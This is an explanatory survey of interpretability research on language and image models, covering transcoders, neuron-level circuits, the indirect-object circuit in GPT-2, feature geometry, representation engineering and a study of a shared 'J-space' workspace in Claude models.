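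*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses a new version of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to identify which part of a long set of instructions influenced a model's answer. In one test, a prompt contained 12 paragraphs of different instructions, and each of eight questions called for one of those paragraphs. For example, a request to multiply 347 by 28 called for the paragraph about showing each step in a calculation. Every question increased the influence traced to the right paragraph, compared with a neutral question. The test is easy in one respect, because Claude wrote both the paragraphs and the questions so that each question had a single correct match.

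### Transcoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, so its features approximate the computation in between. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

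Researchers can then swap a model's MLP layers for transcoders and draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on a particular prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the answer. The method treats the attention pattern as fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

When researchers at Anthropic replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, the new model's top prediction agreed with the original's on only about half the prompts. They could get an exact match for a single prompt, but only by copying the original model's attention patterns and normalisation values and adding a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder had missed. These corrections would make even a poor transcoder match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

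Errors also build up from layer to layer in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position in the image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws the error as a separate node in the graph, which shows how much of an answer the features fail to explain, but not what the missing part contains.

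### Circuits made of neurons

Before accepting the drawbacks of learned features, it makes sense to check how well ordinary neurons would do. Arora and colleagues point out that recent circuit studies had mostly skipped this comparison because researchers assumed that neurons were uninterpretable. Studies that did include a neuron-like baseline often used the MLP layer's output, which is computed by multiplying the neurons' activations by the layer's final matrix. That output is a vector in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and a single active neuron typically changes all of the vector's coordinates.

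The main test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The metric m is the difference between the model's output scores for the right and wrong verb forms. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

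To test a circuit, they applied mean ablation to every unit outside it and measured how much of the score survived:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the score when every unit is at its average. If the full model scores 4, the averaged model 0 and the circuit 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They then did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. The same formula should now give a value near 0. A result of 0.5 would mean that the rest of the model can still do half the job, so the circuit has left out units that matter. Arora and colleagues call this second measure completeness, although lower is better.

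Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of similar quality built from the coordinates of MLP outputs. This closed much, but not all, of the gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

The remaining gap came largely from how the researchers chose units. Like Bansal and colleagues, they estimated each unit's importance from gradients instead of replacing units one at a time. The standard method, integrated gradients, changes a unit's activation step by step from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. This took ten passes through the model, and the method gives noisy results in deep networks.

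Their alternative, called RelP, needs one pass. It holds attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed at their values for the sentence, which makes the model almost linear. A neuron in Llama still multiplies two numbers computed from the stream. If these are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the importance of the parts adds up to the whole. The researchers used the simplified model only to rank units and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

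With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two units, so the number of different neurons may be lower still. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same quality. Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers selected them without paired sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons again did far better than MLP outputs and nearly as well as autoencoder features.

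This result is strong evidence against the assumption that neuron circuits must be huge, but it is narrower as a comparison with learned features. The agreement task is simple, and the autoencoders came from existing collections trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on neuron activations, the same place where Arora and colleagues got the best results from neurons. An autoencoder trained on Llama's neuron activations might produce smaller circuits than either the neurons or the existing autoencoders.

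### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew an attribution graph for this question using features from a cross-layer transcoder and grouped the features by meaning. The graph showed a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin, which suggests that the model did not simply recall the answer as a single fact.

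Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the model trained for conversation. They kept each neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the sum of the model's five highest output scores, apart from 12 neurons excluded by hand from all their circuits. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. An earlier project had used a language model to write descriptions of Llama's neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups Anthropic had used.

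To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer.

| Group | Neurons | Did the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

The changes in the model's output matched the labels. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Suppressing the state group did not have the expected effect. Other neurons may carry the same information, the model may not need the general idea of a state once it has identified Texas, or the label may be wrong.

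The researchers knew Anthropic's six groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which makes the match between the two studies less surprising. The steering results are better evidence, because choosing neurons by their descriptions does not guarantee that changing them will have the expected effect. By changing the activation of just one neuron from the "say a capital" group, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

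Analysing neurons therefore gave much the same account of this question as analysing learned features had, without the need to train a dictionary or explain a reconstruction error. But the account covers only 9 per cent of the neurons in the circuit. The other 234 also passed the test for importance, and their roles remain unexplained.

### Small circuits of mixed neurons

A circuit's size shows how many neurons a task depends on, but not what else those neurons do. In the toy network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, for example, each feature used only a few neurons, but those neurons also served other features. Llama's circuit for subject-verb agreement seems to contain mixed neurons too. A neuron in Llama can have a positive or a negative activation, and the two often mean different things. These three are among the most important in the circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries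 and cars:

| Layer | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Verbs meaning "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese | Plural subjects in English |
| 30 | The English word "it" | Russian nouns and pronouns |
| 30 | The end of an English phrase joining two names with "and" | Plural forms in other languages, such as German |

The entries for a single neuron all have something to do with grammar, but nobody would guess from its role in processing English subjects that it also responds to Portuguese verbs. The test sentences are all in English, so they don't show the neuron's other uses, and the circuit looks simpler than its parts are. Other neurons in the circuit are easier to describe, such as one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns across several languages.

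Some of the neurons in the Dallas example also match their group's label only loosely. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the neurons labelled "say Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Each could combine with others to help produce the right answer, but none would identify Dallas or Austin by itself.

For this reason, Arora and colleagues still want a principled way to cluster neurons. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and even more connections. When they pruned a circuit by its connections, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. Grouping neurons that do similar work would shorten the description, and a group may have a clear role even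 when its individual neurons do not. The six groups in the Dallas circuit show what such a description might look like, although the researchers assembled them by hand.

### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers could train a model that is easier to understand instead of untangling a finished one. Before turning to sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues trained models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in the most extreme case only one. This limit prevents superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

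Bricken and colleagues explained the failure with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The data contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which occur one at a time and each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, so training pushes the model toward it. They concluded that limiting neuron activity would not produce fully monosemantic language models.

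In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao et al. (2025) instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. A researcher tracing a circuit through such a model has far fewer connections to follow than in Llama, where almost every weight is nonzero.

Weight-sparse transformers are less capable in practice than dense ones of the same shape. The best sparse model can at most equal the best dense one, because a dense model could copy any sparse model's weights by setting the others to zero. Gao et al. found that sparser weights made circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable. A weight-sparse transformer is also a different model from the ones people use. Its circuits may suggest how a dense model could do the same task, but researchers would still have to check the dense model itself.

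## Evidence for structure larger than a neuron or a head

Polysemantic neurons and induction heads both make it harder to explain a network by labelling its parts one at a time. Some researchers go further and argue that a good explanation needs larger units than neurons and heads. The argument has four steps, and they do not all have the same support:

1. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a single label does not describe them. Researchers have shown this in image classifiers and language models.
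2. Even the simple copying that an induction head does normally needs another head in an earlier layer. Researchers have shown this in small models.
3. A list of parts, each with its label, therefore leaves out things that matter for behaviour, such as which heads read one another's output. This follows from the two findings.
4. Networks also have organisation on a larger scale, and describing it would explain behaviour better than a complete diagram of neurons and heads. This is a conjecture.

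Neither finding implies the conjecture. A network's behaviour could come from many thousands of small circuits that share neurons but have no larger organisation, and any full explanation would then be very long. The case for larger structure therefore depends on finding examples of it. Researchers have looked for them by extending circuit studies to larger parts of the network and by starting from the behaviour of the whole network.

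### Induction heads in a larger circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and traced this ability to 26 attention heads of seven kinds. Their method, path patching, runs the model on the original sentence but replaces what one head sends along a chosen path. The replacement is what that head sends when the model runs on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the score of "Mary" then falls relative to "John", the path matters for the task.

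Together the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

| Kind of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to "went" and also signals the position of the first "John" |
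| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Last word | Reads these signals and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last word | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Last word | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Takes over copying if the name movers are missing |

By the usual definition, an induction head at the second "John" should raise the probability of "went". In this circuit, later heads mainly use its output as a signal of where the first "John" is. To check this, the researchers replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences in which the position signal was different. Patching the S-inhibition heads lowers the score difference between the names, and this replacement produced at least 88 per cent of that drop. Changing the repeated name but keeping its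 position produced less than 8 per cent. Knowing only that these were induction heads would not have been enough to predict what they do here. The researchers did not work out how the heads produce the position signal.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model rules out names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

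The circuit does less well as a complete account of how the model does the task. It kept 87 per cent of the score difference between the two names when the researchers replaced everything outside it with averages. But when they removed all the name movers from the full model, the difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model as differently as possible. Removing the worst set they found left the score differences of the two 3.09 apart, compared with an original score difference of 3.56. The full model evidently has ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out. The study also did not analyse the MLP layers, although the model failed the task when the researchers removed every MLP layer after the first.

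*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80 per cent of the sentences right. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of sentences. The lower figure may reflect a stricter score, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word above both.

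### Families and branches in image classifiers

Studying single neurons in InceptionV1 also revealed families of neurons that detect the same feature at different orientations, so the same description fits every neuron in a family once it is rotated. The curve detectors are one such family. Olah and colleagues found a second, whose neurons detect fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Detecting this contrast seems to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The researchers understood the curve family well enough to set all the weights for curve detection by hand, and their version behaved much like the original.

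*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) studied larger groups of neurons. Some image classifiers have branches, which are parallel sets of neurons that do not connect to one another until a later layer. AlexNet's engineers split its early layers into two branches because the network did not fit on one graphics processor. After training, the first layer contained mostly black-and-white edge detectors in one branch and mostly colour detectors in the other, although nobody had assigned the branches these roles.

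InceptionV1 has branches too. In one of its layers, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If each had an independent one-in-eight chance of being there, this would happen about once in 130 million times. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch with 96 of 480 neurons. The researchers sorted the neurons into these categories themselves, and the branch with the curve-related neurons has larger filters than the others, which may suit curves. But filter size can't explain the split in AlexNet, whose two branches had the same design.

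Engineers chose to divide these networks into branches, so the results mostly show how features group together when the architecture limits their connections. An MLP layer in a language model has no such divisions. Voss and colleagues also found signs of similar groups in the connections between early layers of networks without branches. That result is more interesting for anyone hoping to find modules in a transformer, but it is much less clear-cut.

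In his 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah argues that researchers should look for this kind of structure once they can identify features reliably. He sees work on small parts as a foundation for a more abstract account, and superposition as the main obstacle to building one. This order makes sense because, if researchers group polysemantic neurons by their connections, a feature irrelevant to the task may put two neurons in the same group. But the essay describes what Olah hopes to find and is not evidence that large models contain it.

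### Circles and curves

Some structure is larger than a direction without being a module. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. If Monday is day 0, an idealised version places day d at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Neighbouring days are then about 51 degrees apart, and "two days later" is a rotation by about 103 degrees. The first coordinate alone can't always identify a day. Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, and only the second coordinate (0.78 or −0.78) separates them. The two coordinates also can't be independent features, because each nearly determines the other.

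The researchers found these circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and plotting the activations that each group reconstructed. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, the models' answers tended to change to match. This is evidence that the models use the circle to produce their answers, at least on this task.

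*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, found a more elaborate curve. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line by a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The winding can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without requiring enormous vectors for the largest counts. A straight line would need only one dimension, but it would have to be very long to separate 150 different counts.

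The model represents the line's full width on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that they match when the line is nearly full, which gives an estimate of the space left. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the next word. The researchers also found features that each respond to a range of counts. These features describe the same computation in pieces, but a list of them would not show that the counts lie in order along a curve or that the heads rotate it.

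These results are evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction. They are weaker evidence against bottom-up research, since researchers found both structures by examining features and attention heads. They also don't show that this kind of geometry is common, because weekdays and character counts have an obvious order that many concepts lack.

### Finding a direction for a concept

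In representation engineering, a top-down method, Zou and colleagues extract a direction for a concept by comparing prompts that differ in it. To study honesty, they take a set of statements and put each one in two prompts, with instructions to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. They record the activations h⁺ and h⁻ in a chosen layer and take the difference for each pair:

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

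Taking the difference removes most of what the two prompts share, such as the subject of the statement. The researchers then use principal component analysis to find the direction v along which the differences are largest. For example, if three pairs had the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the direction would be (1, 0), because the first coordinate is always 2 and the second varies around 0.

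The dot product v·h of the concept's direction v and the activations h scores new text for the concept. Adding a multiple of v to the activations should strengthen the concept, and removing the component along v should weaken it. Zou and colleagues used such scores to flag statements where a model was likely to be lying, and could make a model more or less honest by adding or subtracting the direction. Function vectors, made by averaging over prompts for a task, work in a similar way.

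This procedure doesn't require knowing what any single neuron does, so it applies to a large model as easily as to a small one. However, the quality of the direction depends on how well the contrasting prompts isolate the intended trait. If the prompts for a dishonest person also made the model write more dramatically, v would mix dishonesty with drama. Tests on other kinds of text can reveal this only if researchers think of the right ones.

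### Whether to start from the parts

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, and Laura Hiscott argue against bottom-up work in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard a large model as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of interactions. An explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out most of these interactions. If the omitted ones are individually weak but matter together, the explanation will fail in cases that nobody examined. An explanation that included them all would be about as hard to follow as the model. They add that bottom-up methods have produced little of practical use after years of work and investment, and that scientists who study other complex systems do not insist on starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the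 weather without tracking molecules.

The indirect-object circuit supports part of this argument. Explaining how a small model handles one kind of sentence took 26 heads, and the explanation still failed its hardest test. But how far a network can be compressed is an empirical question, and in the families and curves, many parts turned out to be describable together briefly. The neuron-level circuits for subject-verb agreement are also smaller than most researchers had expected.

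Defenders of bottom-up work reply that a direction that steers behaviour does not explain how the model computes that behaviour. Suppose a model's output depends on a + b, where a is the model's estimate of whether a statement is true and b is always zero on ordinary text. Changing b affects the output just as much as changing a. A researcher who found b could therefore steer the model without learning anything about how it normally computes that estimate.

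Zou and colleagues' other tests rule out this extreme case, because b would not vary with the truth of the statement and removing it would have no effect. Even when a direction passes every test, the tests don't show what computes it or which later parts of the model read it. This matters for predicting how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, where the usual link between the direction and the behaviour may not hold. The same objection applies to some bottom-up work. Researchers often also use steering to confirm their labels for features or groups of neurons, and unless they trace the connections between them, these labels explain no more than an honesty direction does.

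Both sides can use the comparison with the weather. Engineers relied on the laws of thermodynamics before physicists could derive them from the motion of molecules, so researchers can develop a high-level account before they have a low-level one. But those laws were precise and held for many substances, and nobody has yet found a comparable law for directions such as honesty. Researchers have only found directions that work well on the models and texts they have tried.

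In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely, without fully joining either side. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes starting from concrete safety problems, measuring progress on tasks that stand in for those problems, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. A probe, a steering direction or a sparse autoencoder is acceptable if it does better on the task than the alternatives. Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach and the pursuit of complete understanding as two of six current orientations in the field. A method's usefulness on such tasks is a sensible reason to work on it, but it does not settle what the right unit of explanation is, because a crude tool may catch a problem that a more accurate theory is too slow or incomplete to help with.

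### A shared format for intermediate steps

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models have a small, privileged set of representations that many parts of the network share. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

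The researchers looked for directions that dispose the model to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a tiny change in the residual stream at one position t alters the final layer at that position and at every later position t′. They then averaged the results over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying J by the model's output matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, which the researchers call its J-lens vector. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. If a change along some direction raises the score of "spider" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the rest, the average effect is zero.

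At any one position, only about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active beyond the level of chance. Together they account for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The researchers use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors. The J-space carries recognisable content from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

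### Swapping and removing concepts

One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values, and left everything else unchanged. This changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

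Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not show that the model uses an intermediate step. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which is hard to explain if both swaps work in the same way.

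In a more demanding test, the researchers checked whether the J-space matters more than other directions that carry the same concept. For 90 questions, they found a direction for the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this direction into the part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. When they also held the J-space fixed, so that later layers could not write the concept back into it, swapping the rest worked in only 6 per cent of cases.

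Some tasks barely depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model identified the passage's language as French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Line breaking gives a similar result. While the model is only continuing a fixed-width passage, it uses the line length to place its line breaks, but numbers for that length do not appear in the lens. They appear when someone asks for the count. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changes the reported length from 46 to 65 but does not move the line breaks. The curve that earlier researchers found for character counts therefore seems to guide line breaking from outside the J-space, although a version of the same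 information can enter it.

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements barely changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate steps it had written.

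### How much the workspace study explains

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claim that the J-space has several functions of a global workspace, such as making information available for report and for many operations. They do not claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. They found no clearly separate modules for a workspace to connect. They describe the lens as an approximation that can only name concepts with a single token, and they can't always interpret its output. Its lack of meaningful output in the early layers may be a limitation of the method.

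Anthropic published invited responses from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda writes there that he replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but not of every detail about its properties. On some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the timing evidence may not be equally clear in every model. He offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

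The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, see many parallels between that theory and the J-space. They also point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions use the same units as everything else in the network, so a researcher labelling neurons one at a time could easily miss it.

The study is good evidence for structure larger than a neuron or a head. It identifies a format that many computations share and distinguishes tasks that need it from tasks that don't. But the researchers made this distinction by testing individual tasks, and they can't yet predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

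Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and he puts the lens in the first group. It can show that "spider" is an intermediate step, but not how the model got from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight. Researchers would still need to trace the parts of the model that write to the J-space and read from it to find that out.

The researchers selected the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that best preserve J-lens vectors when copying them between positions. They then inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model to report what it detected. Removing the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5 per cent of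 positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. The selected heads help move content that is already in the J-space, but the researchers have not found the mechanism that determines what enters it.
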